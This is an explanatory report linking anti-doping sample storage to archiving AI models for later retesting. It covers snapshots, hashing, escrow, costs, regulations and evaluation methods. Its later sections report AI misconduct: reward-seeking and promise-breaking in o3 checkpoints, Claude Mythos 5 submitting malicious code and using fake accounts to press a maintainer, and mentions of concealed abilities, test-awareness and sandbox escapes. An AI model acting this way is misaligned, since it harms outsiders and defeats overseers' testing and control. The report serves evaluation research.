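By this measure, likely detection by a later retest deters about three-quarters as much as likely detection at the event. This gives some support for storing samples as a deterrent, but the survey specified a high chance of detection and did not specify how many years later it would happen. Only 7% of the athletes had competed internationally, so probably few of them had ever had samples stored for years.

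An earlier study found a weaker effect. *Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime* (Westmattelmann, Dreiskämper and colleagues, 2018) reports that athletes in that study regarded later detection as only half as strong a deterrent as detection soon after the sample was taken. The figure apparently comes from a survey by Huybers and Mazanov, who asked athletes to choose between pairs of situations that combined several benefits and drawbacks. If the athletes had an eight-year delay in mind, this would imply an annual discount factor of about 0.92, towards the patient end of the range in the example.

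Westmattelmann and Dreiskämper's team also surveyed 146 elite German cyclists and track and field athletes. On a scale from 1 (not effective) to 5 (very effective), they rated more retesting of stored samples 3.73 on average. Better detection methods scored 4.29, longer bans 4.01 and more frequent testing 3.63. The athletes thought more retesting would be about as effective as more frequent testing, though those who chose to respond may have been more supportive of anti-doping than most.

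Surveys of Danish elite athletes suggest that testing influences some athletes less than others. In *Deterrence by risk of detection?* (Overbye, 2017), 24% regarded neither the likelihood of being tested nor that of being caught as a deterrent, and 8% did not regard a ban as a deterrent either. By contrast, athletes in the Australian survey *Drug testing in sport* (2010) generally endorsed testing as an effective deterrent.

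*Athletes' perceptions of anti-doping sanctions* (Overbye, Knudsen and colleagues, 2015), another Danish survey, found that 78% of athletes saw a ban as a deterrent, but 77% saw social consequences as a greater one. This strengthens the case for storage, because a retired athlete can still lose the respect of friends, family and the public. Bans deterred older men less, which fits the idea that bans matter less near the end of a career. *To dope or not to dope* likewise found that younger athletes identified more deterrents than older men did. Youth alone therefore does not reliably predict who will be undeterred by the prospect of a retest, and the number of years left in a career may matter more.

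In Ring and colleagues' survey, an increased risk of death deterred Jo more than any other situation, with an average rating of 1.24. A popular claim, by contrast, holds that many athletes would take a drug that guaranteed success but killed them a few years later. If that is true, a retest in eight years would hardly worry them. Moston and colleagues (2017) describe how retellings have distorted the idea.

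Anti-doping officials disagree about what best deters doping. *Strategic priorities and barriers to an effective anti-doping programme* (2026) surveyed 31 leaders of European national agencies. Of these, 52% considered education the best deterrent, 35% chose a high risk of detection (a category that included storing and retesting samples), and 13% chose tougher penalties.

### How many athletes dope anyway

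Anonymous surveys find far more doping than laboratory tests do. The best known, *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018), covered 2,167 athletes at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. The IOC had begun storing Olympic samples seven years earlier.

The survey hid whether any particular athlete had admitted doping. Something only the athlete knows, such as a birthday, determines whether they answer a question about doping or a harmless one. Suppose two-thirds of athletes get the doping question, and half of those who get the harmless one answer yes. If 30% of all athletes answer yes, about 17 percentage points come from the harmless question. The other 13 come from the two-thirds who got the doping question, so about 20% of athletes have doped.

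*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) later analysed a second survey, which some athletes at the same events took. It contained one statement about doping and four about birthdays, each true of about half of all people, and athletes reported only how many of the five were true. Athletes who have not doped should average two, so a group average of 2.2 would mean that 20% have doped.

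The estimates cover the previous 12 months. The University of Tübingen, where Ulrich works, gives the share of positive tests at each event.

| | First survey | Second survey | Positive tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| World Championships | 43.6% | 21.2% | 0.5% |
| Pan-Arab Games | 57.1% | 10.6% | 3.6% |

The surveys also differ on which event had more doping. The second survey has wide margins of error, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 33% for the World Championships. Petróczi and colleagues, who belong to WADA's working group on the prevalence of doping, estimate that about 32% of athletes there did not follow that survey's instructions. They warn against assuming that the higher figure must be closer to the truth. According to *Illegal performance enhancing drugs and doping in sport*, a separate analysis of blood data from 2,737 elite athletics competitors found signs of blood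 doping in 14% on average.

Even the lower estimates suggest that tests miss most doping. Dividing the share of positive tests by the survey estimates gives a p0 of 1% to 2% at the World Championships and 6% to 34% at the Pan-Arab Games. These figures are crude because some athletes had doped months earlier and officials do not choose whom to test at random, but they show that the 5% in the example is plausible.

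High levels of doping do not prove that testing fails to deter, because more athletes might have doped without it. A low rate of positive tests is also ambiguous. Lauritzen and Solheim, who both work for Norway's anti-doping agency, calculate that 0.66% of samples collected between 2013 and 2019 led to a violation. Between 2012 and 2019, the number of samples rose by 35%, but the number of positives rose by only 6%. Lauritzen and Solheim suggest that the extra testing may have deterred athletes. But the same figures would result if agencies had tested more low-risk athletes, or if dopers had become better at avoiding detection.

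A survey of American elite athletes is similarly hard to interpret. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* (2024) found no more doping in sports that USADA considers high-risk, where athletes usually face the most tests, than in other sports. Frequent testing may have offset the greater temptation in those sports. But the risk ratings could be wrong, or the most tested athletes could be the least willing to admit doping.

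### A simulation of storage

Westmattelmann, Sprenger and colleagues used a computer simulation to study sample storage because no data from real sport link storage policies to later violations. In the model, 40% of athletes weigh the costs and benefits of doping, 30% follow the people around them, 20% refuse on moral grounds and 10% may break the rules by mistake. Ten athletes are tested at each competition, and the first test detects 20% of the dopers among them. Retests become more sensitive the longer a sample is stored.

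The researchers ran the simulation 20,000 times, varying the number of retested samples from two to ten and the storage time from two to eight periods. They summarised the results in an equation:

percentage who dope = 44.78 − 0.38 × √(samples retested) − 0.62 × √(storage periods)

Increasing storage from two periods to eight reduces doping by only about 0.9 percentage points. Increasing retests from two to ten as well brings the total reduction to about 1.5 points. The extra retests reduce doping less than longer storage does, but they increase detection more.

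Even these small effects are uncertain. For four samples and four storage periods, the equation gives a doping rate of about 43%, but 26% of athletes doped in the paper's baseline scenario, which has the same settings. The simulation also assumes that some athletes respond to the risk of punishment, so it can't establish that real ones do. Westmattelmann and colleagues say that their results are not empirical evidence.

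### London and the defenders' reply

The retests of London samples are the clearest challenge to the official claims that storing samples deters doping. The IOC had stored samples since 2004 under a public policy, which evidently did not deter the dozens of athletes who arrived in 2012 with detectable steroids in their bodies.

However, those athletes had little reason to expect a retest to succeed. Retests of the Athens samples caught five athletes, according to Medical Xpress (2019). Retests of the Beijing samples had also produced only five violations by the time of the London Games, all for CERA. If one in ten of the roughly 10,900 athletes in Beijing had doped, those five were about 0.5% of the dopers. With p1 at 0.005, the retest term in the model is below 0.005 even for an athlete who does not discount the future. London therefore shows that storage deters poorly when retests rarely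 catch anyone. The wave of positive retests in 2016 made the threat more believable, but too many other things changed before Rio to isolate its effect.

Defenders of retesting can reply that it is worthwhile even if it deters nobody, because it corrects the results. Retests uncovered 57% of the 134 doping violations that affected medals at the Summer Olympics between 1968 and 2012, according to an analysis cited by Westmattelmann, Sprenger and colleagues.

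Retesting can also remove athletes who would otherwise dope again, as it did before Rio, when the 2016 retests led to bans. But this works only if the result arrives while the athlete is still competing. A positive retest of the weightlifter Ilya Ilin's Beijing sample before 2012 could have kept him out of the London Games, where he won a second gold that he later lost. The ITA reduced this problem by starting the Rio retests with athletes who might compete in Paris.

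## Archiving AI models so that they can be tested later

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with precautionary protections against weapons misuse and retired it on 15 June 2026, about 13 months later, according to its *Model deprecations*. Requests to a retired model fail, so anyone who now devises a better test of Claude Opus 4's weapons knowledge needs Anthropic to supply a working copy. An athlete's sample bottle holds everything a laboratory has to analyse, but a working copy of an AI model has many separate parts, and a developer can change some of them without changing the model's name.

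### What a snapshot has to contain

The weights are the only part of an archived model that nobody can rebuild. Training involves random choices, so a developer could repeat it on the same data and still get different weights. Running the weights also requires software.

| Part of the snapshot | What it does | Effect if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned | No retest is possible |
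| Tokenizer | Turns text into numbers and back | Output is nonsense or subtly worse |
| Inference code and numeric precision | Run the calculations | The model won't run, or gives different answers |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | Refusals and style may change |
| Safety filters | Block dangerous questions and answers | The test can't show what ordinary users could obtain |
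| Tools | Let the model search, run code and so on | The model looks less capable than it was |
| Sampling settings | Control how it chooses words and how long it works | Old and new scores aren't comparable |
| Original test transcripts | Record the first tests in full | Nobody can check the restored copy |

A tokenizer assigns a number to each word or part of a word. Number 5,000 might stand for "river" in one tokenizer and a comma in another, so the wrong tokenizer scrambles everything the model reads. A nearly identical tokenizer is more dangerous for an evaluator, because the model's answers still look normal but its scores fall.

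Numeric precision matters because developers often round a model's weights, for example from 16 bits each to 8, to make it cheaper to run. Rounding slightly changes the model's score for each possible next word. If two words have almost equal scores, rounding can reverse their order and change the rest of the answer. Average performance may hardly change, but the 16-bit weights alone are not an exact copy of an 8-bit model that people used. The code that runs the model also depends on particular chips and versions of other software, so an archivist has to store the whole software environment and check periodically that it still runs.

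The main sampling setting is the temperature, T, which determines how often the model picks a word other than its favourite. If z is a word's score:

chance of choosing a word = e^(z/T) ÷ the sum of e^(z/T) for all possible words

When two candidate words have scores that differ by 2, the model picks the higher-scoring one 88% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. The number of attempts can matter even more. A model that completes a dangerous task in 2% of attempts will probably fail a single trial, but it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

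An evaluator should be able to run the model with its safety filters, to measure what an ordinary user could have obtained, and without them, to measure what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. The European Union's voluntary code for the most capable general-purpose models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), already asks developers to give evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards, along with the system prompt and past test results where appropriate.

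Tools are the hardest part to preserve. A model that searches the web in 2032 will find pages written after its release, possibly including the answers to the test. Evaluators can store the original search results and replay them, but that only works when the model repeats a search it made the first time it was tested.

The original transcripts let an evaluator check that the restored copy works properly. Suppose a model solved 40% of 200 tasks when it was new. Two runs of the same model could differ by up to about 10 percentage points by chance. A restored copy that scores 34% may therefore be working properly, but one that scores 20% almost certainly has a fault or different settings. Evaluators can also regrade old transcripts with a better method without running the model, much as a laboratory can search its old instrument readings without thawing a sample.

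Under the EU code (main text in *AI Act Documents*), developers send a report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The report includes at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. If a model misbehaves in 1% of its runs, five random examples have only about a 5% chance of including a run where it misbehaved, so an archive needs to keep the inputs and outputs from every run.

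### Released versions and training checkpoints

According to the EU code's glossary, one model may have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. An archivist who wants to know how dangerous a product was needs the version that people used. If the developer rewrites the system prompt every week, the archivist can store each new prompt with the dates it was in use and keep a single copy of the weights.

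A training checkpoint is a copy of a model that the developer saves during training, mostly so that training can resume after a crash. Most checkpoints are never released, but they can help an evaluator investigate whether a developer trained a model to fail a known test. If a checkpoint from before the final stage of training can do a dangerous task and the released model can't, the developer may have removed the ability or taught the model to conceal it. To find out which, the evaluator has to try to restore the ability in the released model, for example with a little extra training.

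Storing every checkpoint would be wasteful. A checkpoint used to resume training must hold the training program's running averages as well as the model's weights, which typically makes it at least six times as large as the 16-bit weights alone. An evaluator doesn't need the running averages. A sensible archive would keep each released version, the version with the fewest safeguards and the weights from just before the main stages of safety training.

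### What a hash proves

The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half of the fingerprint's bits. Nobody knows how to make a second file with the same fingerprint, and the chance that an unrelated file matches is one in 2^256 (about 10^77).

For a model, the procedure could work like this:

1. On the day of release, the developer calculates a hash for each file in the snapshot and lists them all.
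2. It hashes the list and deposits the result with an outside body, which records the date.
3. Years later, an evaluator recalculates all the hashes from the stored files.
4. If the final hash matches the deposited one, every file is the same as on the day of the deposit.

The deposit is safe to publish because nobody can work out the weights from it. Hashing each file separately also limits the harm from a faulty disk, since the evaluator can see which file has changed and still trust the others.

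A matching hash does not prove that the stored file was the model the developer served to users. A developer could store a weaker model and deposit its hash on release day, and the two would still match ten years later. To guard against this, an evaluator could question the public service while the model is on sale and keep the answers. Ideally, the evaluator would use an ordinary paid account that the developer doesn't recognise, much as WADA sends its laboratories double-blind samples.

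Suppose a true copy, run with the same settings, matches the first word of the recorded answer on 99% of the questions, with small rounding differences causing the mismatches, and a substitute matches on 90%. With 300 questions, the true copy would match about 297 times and the substitute about 270, a gap far too large to be chance. The questions also need to cover dangerous subjects, because a developer could deposit a copy that it had trained to fail only on those, and that copy might answer everything else exactly as the original did.

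Hardware could provide stronger proof. Some chips can run software in a protected area and sign a statement identifying that software. The EU code recommends such chips, where appropriate, to protect weights from theft while a model is running. If the signed statement included the hash of the weights, an outsider could confirm that the public service was using the archived file. The developer would have to set this up before release, because the chips can't prove which weights produced earlier answers.

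### Who should hold the copy

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to keep the only copy. This adds no new place to steal the weights from, but it leaves the evidence with the company that has the most to lose from a bad result, the same weakness that allowed the Moscow archive to be corrupted. The copy can also be lost without anyone intending it, through a bankruptcy or because nobody remembers what the file is for.

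Depositing a hash of a model snapshot elsewhere costs almost nothing and makes it possible to detect later changes to the snapshot. It does not stop the developer from deleting it, in which case the hash proves only that the snapshot once existed.

An escrow agent could hold a second copy of the model. Escrow agents already store the source code of commercial software and release it to customers if the supplier goes out of business. For a model, the contract would have to specify who can order a test, where it takes place and whether the developer can object. The agent doesn't need to be able to read the file. The developer can encrypt it and split the key into three parts, so that opening the file requires any two of them.

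The developer, the agent and a regulator might each hold one part, with any two parts enough to open the file. If each holder has an independent 5% chance of losing its part over ten years, the chance that at least two lose theirs, leaving the file unreadable, is about 0.7%. A thief with an independent 5% chance of stealing each part would also have about a 0.7% chance of being able to open the file. The agent and the regulator could open it together if the developer refused to cooperate.

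A government body could hold the copy and penalise a developer that deposited the wrong file. But it would attract foreign spies, and other parts of the government might want to use the model for purposes other than testing. If several governments each demanded a copy, attackers would have more places to target. Government custody also doesn't guarantee honesty, since a state security service swapped the doping samples at Sochi.

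For most models, it is probably enough for the developer to keep a copy and for an outside party to hold a hash of it. An encrypted copy in escrow is easier to justify for the few models whose test results determine whether a company must add safeguards. If a developer has published the weights, outsiders can keep their own copy, though they may still lack the system prompt and filters the developer used in its own service.

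### The risk of theft

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't get the weights back. Each additional copy increases the risk of theft. If, hypothetically, each storage site had a 1% chance of a successful theft each year, the chance of at least one theft over ten years would be about 10% with one site and 26% with three. In practice, some copies can be more secure than others. An archive copy can stay encrypted and disconnected from any network, whereas a model in daily use sits on many networked machines. One offline copy therefore adds little risk while the model is on sale, but after the model is retired, the archive may be the only place left to steal it from.

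The EU code sets out measures to protect weights that are not publicly available. They include:

- a register of every device and location that holds a copy
- alerts if anyone copies the weights to an unapproved device
- strong encryption in storage and in transit
- restricted physical access, with regular inspections.

These rules would help an archivist, but they also give developers a reason to delete models instead of archiving them. Under the code, a developer must protect a model until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and deletion is the quickest way to end the expense. This incentive will weaken over time because the duty does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, and more archived models will qualify as public models improve.

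### What storage costs

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes. Amazon's long-standing US list price for standard cloud storage is about 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, so storing the model would cost about $550 a year. Amazon's cheapest archive service, which takes hours or days to return a file, has charged about a tenth of a cent per gigabyte a month. At that rate, storage would cost about $24 a year, almost the same as the IOC's budget for storing one athlete's sample.

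Keeping the model ready to answer questions costs far more than storing it, because the weights must be held in the memory of specialised chips. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 2 terabytes of weights need at least 15 chips, which in practice means two servers with eight each. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, 16 chips cost about $420,000 a year, more than 700 times as much as standard storage.

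The difference grows with the number of models. Anthropic's status table lists 25 current and recently retired models. The company does not publish their sizes, but if each had a trillion parameters, storing them all would cost about $14,000 a year and keeping them running would cost over $10 million. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to their number.

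But an archive doesn't need to keep its models running. The EU code suggests that an evaluation should usually last at least 20 business days. Renting the same 16 chips around the clock for four weeks would cost about $32,000. It is harder to predict the cost of the engineering work needed to make ten-year-old software run on the chips available by then.

### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Since November 2025 the promise has also covered new models in significant internal use. This could be valuable, because some of the systems that broke out of their test environments in 2026 were research models. It is unclear whether the promise covers experimental models that the company used only briefly.

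The commitment does not mention the tokenizer, the code, the prompts or the filters. Anthropic wants to be able to make old models available again, so it presumably intends to keep whatever it needs to run them, but that wouldn't include the original test transcripts. The company also promises to interview each model before retirement and keep the interview transcripts. These record the model's comments on its own development and use, so an evaluator would learn little from them about dangerous abilities.

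Anthropic gives four reasons for the policy: research on past models, users' attachment to them, the models' possible welfare, and tests in which some models misbehaved when they faced replacement. Retesting by outsiders is not among them. The policy gives outsiders no right of access to the models, and they cannot check whether Anthropic is following it.

The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights would end if the company shut down, and suggests that Anthropic could arrange for others to take over the weights. An escrow contract could do this.

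Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers and, on request, to developers, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Researchers can therefore still run new tests on it. Anthropic has not committed to keeping every model available after retirement.

### What the law requires

The safety chapter of the EU code, which elaborates on the AI Act, requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) covers earlier versions of the model's general documentation. Signatories must protect these records from "unintended alterations", a phrase that does not obviously cover deliberate editing like that in Moscow.

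*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest AI models to publish reports about them. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, and only developers that do so must keep the unredacted information.

New York's RAISE Act initially went further. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the version passed by the legislature in 2025 required large developers to keep information on specific tests and their results while a model was in use and for five years afterwards. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* later repealed and replaced the article containing this requirement. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE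 Act* describes the amended law's requirements for transparency reports as identical to California's.

| Promise or rule | Covers weights? | Material covered | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commitment | Yes | Weights and retirement interviews | The company's lifetime |
| EU code, safety chapter | No | Descriptions of the model, evaluations and safeguards | 10 years from market release |
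| EU code, safety chapter | No | Records of serious incidents | 5 years |
| EU code, transparency chapter | No | Earlier versions of model documentation | 10 years from market release |
| SB 53 | No | Unredacted information behind published reports | 5 years |
| RAISE Act, as amended | No | Unredacted information behind published reports | 5 years |

None of these laws or codes requires a developer to keep a model. An investigator who has only the documents can check what the developer reported but can't run a new test. The EU code also expects evaluations to be reproducible, and a developer can help show that they are by giving the AI Office its test data, code and methods. But if the developer deleted the weights, the AI Office could no longer repeat the evaluation.

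The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has had enforceable powers to examine models itself since August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model if documents are not enough to establish whether the developer has complied with the AI Act, or to investigate risks on a European scale. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission can demand access to the weights, the source code and the machines that host the model. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did.

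The time limits resemble those in sport. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. A request for access to a model restarts the five years, but the total can't exceed ten years, not counting time in court. If a breach ended on 1 March 2027 and the Commission requested access on 1 February 2032, it would have until 1 February 2037 to impose a fine.

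By then the developer might have nothing left to hand over. The regulation does not require developers to preserve a model in case the Commission asks for it, and the EU code accepts secure deletion. The Commission could fix this by adding the weights of released models to the records that signatories already keep for ten years. Storage would cost a few hundred dollars a year for each model, but most of the expense would be security.

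## Testing stored models with newer and undisclosed tests

Researchers have already run newer tests on older AI models, sometimes with the developer's help. Their results show what testers can still learn from a stored model, and how easily its score can change even if the model stays the same.

### Older models under newer tests

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI examined four checkpoints of o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. The checkpoints came from different stages of one run of reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training favours whatever scores well. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. A team with some of the same members had already tested the earliest and latest checkpoints in 2025.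 The 2026 study tested whether training had taught the model to aim for what the grader rewards instead of what its users or developers want. An ordinary test can't distinguish these aims when the grader rewards what the developers want.

The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, about a fictional world in which the grader prefers one coding style and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite.
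2. They trained one copy of the checkpoint on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared how often each used the style.

If both copies follow the grader's supposed preference, the model favors the grader. The study covered six pairs of parties, three style choices and both directions, which required 36 trained copies of each checkpoint. A laboratory could not run 36 such experiments on one bottle of urine because each test uses some of it up, whereas copying a model leaves the original intact. On average across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during the training run, while the outcomes of conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little.

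The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. For its coding-style results the study used a log-odds scale, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move:

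gap = ln(p1 ÷ (1 − p1)) − ln(p2 ÷ (1 − p2))

Here p1 and p2 are the rates in the two copies. For the broken promises, the formula gives a gap of about 4.2 at the late checkpoint and 0.75 at the early one.

As controls, the researchers trained three models to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most cases, though it struggled with the model that was meant to please users. It also found a much stronger pull towards the grader in a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had separately trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. The evidence from o3 still comes from a single training run, and the increase was less certain on some tests than on others. Training on either set of documents also pushed the early checkpoint's promise-breaking well below its original rate, so the gap between the copies is more informative than either rate alone.

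Britain's AISI could study a recorded incident from July 2026, when it was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs.

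*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident from its transcript. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers stopped the transcript just before the attack, edited the summary and let the model carry on in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four, Mythos 5 usually agreed, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every replay with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. They also ran the replays on six other models, of which only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked.

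They then tested eight models on 100 new simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---:|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
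| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it predicted that the attack would fail, so a retest with an easier target might be positive. The rate for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because it often reached the limit on how much text it could process. The lower rates of newer Claude models are hard to interpret because those models more often identified the situation as a possible test of their behaviour.

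METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, has revised its scores by enlarging its set of tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task the model should complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The current set has about 230, and each model typically attempts each task eight times (METR, 2026). The current scores use the same method as the originals, and METR keeps both on its website.

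A model's time horizon can therefore change although its weights have not. METR fits a curve to the results, and a simplified version is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + t/h)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the time horizon. A model that solves half of the one-hour tasks has a horizon of one hour. If the evaluator adds new one-hour tasks that are harder for AI, and the model's success rate at that length falls to 40%, its horizon drops to 40 minutes. METR considered allowing a task's difficulty for AI to differ from the time people need. It called the effect unclear, but thought it unlikely to move the estimates outside their existing margins of error.

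### Finding out why a result changed

A stored model may score differently on a retest because the new test is different, because the evaluator is better at eliciting its abilities, or because the restored copy does not run as the original did. Better elicitation can have a large effect. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes tests that varied only the number of tokens (words or parts of words) a model could process on each task. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased one model's time horizon on hacking tasks from about 40 minutes to about four hours. This horizon is measured at an 80% success rate, whereas METR uses 50%. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with limits of 10 million tokens or more.

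Older models may gain less from a bigger token budget. AISI says that until recently extra tokens rarely changed results, because many models got stuck early. More tokens help most on tasks where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

An evaluator can separate the three explanations by changing one thing at a time.

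1. **Rerun the old test.** The evaluator checks the files against their hash, restores the original settings and repeats the first assessment. If the score differs by more than chance would explain, something is wrong with the copy or the settings, and there is no point in going further until the evaluator finds the fault.
2. **Run the new test with the old elicitation.** The token budget, tools and number of attempts stay the same. The evaluator also gives both tests to a few other models, because a score of 24% on one test and 21% on another may only mean that the tests differ in difficulty.
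3. **Vary the elicitation.** The evaluator raises the token budget, then adds better tools, more attempts or extra training, and records the effect of each.

In this invented example, a model from 2027 gets a retest in 2030.

| Year | Test | Token budget | Score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2027 | Old | 2.5 million | 20% |
| 2030 | Old | 2.5 million | 21% |
| 2030 | New | 2.5 million | 24% |
| 2030 | Old | 50 million | 46% |
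| 2030 | New | 50 million | 55% |

The middle rows show that the copy works and that the old test would have detected most of the ability if the evaluator had allowed more tokens. Someone who saw only the first and last rows might conclude instead that the old test had missed a serious danger.

Extra training needs particular care because it can teach a model something it did not know. To check for this, the evaluator can give the same training to a weaker model that lacks the ability. If the weaker model also gains the ability, the training may have created it in the tested model instead of uncovering it.

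Evaluators comparing models over many years also have a reason to keep an old setup. AISI still limits some tests to 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable, although it knows that the limit understates what models can do. But even a standard setup can vary. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR slightly modified the software that lets models act as agents when it tested o1 and o1-preview, two earlier OpenAI models.

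### A better instrument or a stricter limit

A doping laboratory may use a more sensitive instrument on an old sample but may not apply a stricter limit. The same distinction applies to AI models. Suppose a developer must add safeguards to any model with a time horizon of ten hours on hacking tasks. AISI estimates that the best models have a horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Such a model would pass with the smaller budget and fail with the larger one, and the retest would reveal an ability the model had all along. If a regulator instead lowered the threshold to one hour, the original two-hour result would become a failure even though nobody had learned anything new about the model.

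It may still be right to apply a lower threshold when deciding whether to keep selling an old model, but it would be unfair to penalise the developer for releasing it under the earlier threshold.

Retesting a stored model with better elicitation is harder to interpret than retesting a stored urine sample with a better instrument. A steroid was in the athlete's urine on the day of the test, whether or not anyone could detect it. But a model's weights may contain an ability that nobody yet knows how to elicit or can afford the tokens to reach. AISI points out that such abilities become more accessible as tokens get cheaper. A retest in 2030 can therefore show that a model is dangerous in 2030 without showing that its developer was careless in 2027. To judge the developer, the evaluator should also report the result with methods and budgets that were reasonable in 2027.

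A new test can also change the limit unintentionally. Two instruments can measure a drug in the same units, but 50% on one AI test is not equivalent to 50% on another. If a rule requires safeguards at 50%, switching to a harder test relaxes the rule. To keep the limit the same, the evaluator would have to run both tests on the same group of models and find which score on the new test corresponds to 50% on the old one.

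### False alarms

An archive makes it cheap to run many tests, and some will give a positive result by mistake. If a harmless model takes 20 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.99^20 = 0.18

If each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, a model with no dangerous abilities has about an 18% chance of triggering at least one false alarm across 20 independent tests. With 25 stored models and 20 tests each, the evaluator runs 500 tests and should expect about five false alarms. Suppose four of the 500 tests concern a dangerous ability that the model does have, and each detects it 75% of the time. The evaluator should then expect about three true alarms and five false ones, so most of the alarms would be wrong even though each test seems reliable.

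One remedy is to require stronger evidence before a test raises an alarm. A false-alarm rate of 0.05% per test cuts the chance of any false alarm in 20 tests to about 1%, but a test that strict will miss more real dangers. Another remedy is to confirm each alarm with a different test, much as a laboratory screens a urine sample and then runs a more specific analysis. If the second test also has a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the first test's, the expected number of false alarms falls from five to 0.05, while about 2.25 of the three true alarms remain.

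The second test has to be independent of the first to confirm its result. Reusing the same questions repeats any error in the answer key, and reusing the same automated grader repeats its mistakes. A useful second test has new questions and, if possible, a different way of marking the answers.

Trying many kinds of elicitation creates the same problem. If an evaluator runs each of the 20 tests in ten ways and reports only the highest score, there are 200 chances of a false alarm. If the 200 results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 87%. The evaluator can guard against this by deciding beforehand which combinations of test and elicitation method will count. The danger is smaller when success is hard to achieve by luck. If a model writes a program that breaks into a test computer, the evaluator can run the program again and see whether it works.

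The 1% error rate may be a guess, especially for an undisclosed test that few people have tried. If an evaluator runs a test on 50 harmless models without a false alarm, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%. At 6%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 tests would be 71%.

### How a secret test leaks

An outside evaluator's questions normally pass through the developer's servers, where the developer can record them along with the model's answers. Employees could then study the questions, or the records could end up in the next model's training data. If the test has several steps, the records also show which tools the evaluator provided and what kind of behaviour it was looking for.

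Some companies offer not to keep the data, but Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether such offers cover outside evaluations, or whether an evaluator could verify that a company had not kept the data. Some evaluators therefore hold questions back. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles for AI models, tested o3 on a "semi-private" set rather than their fully private one.

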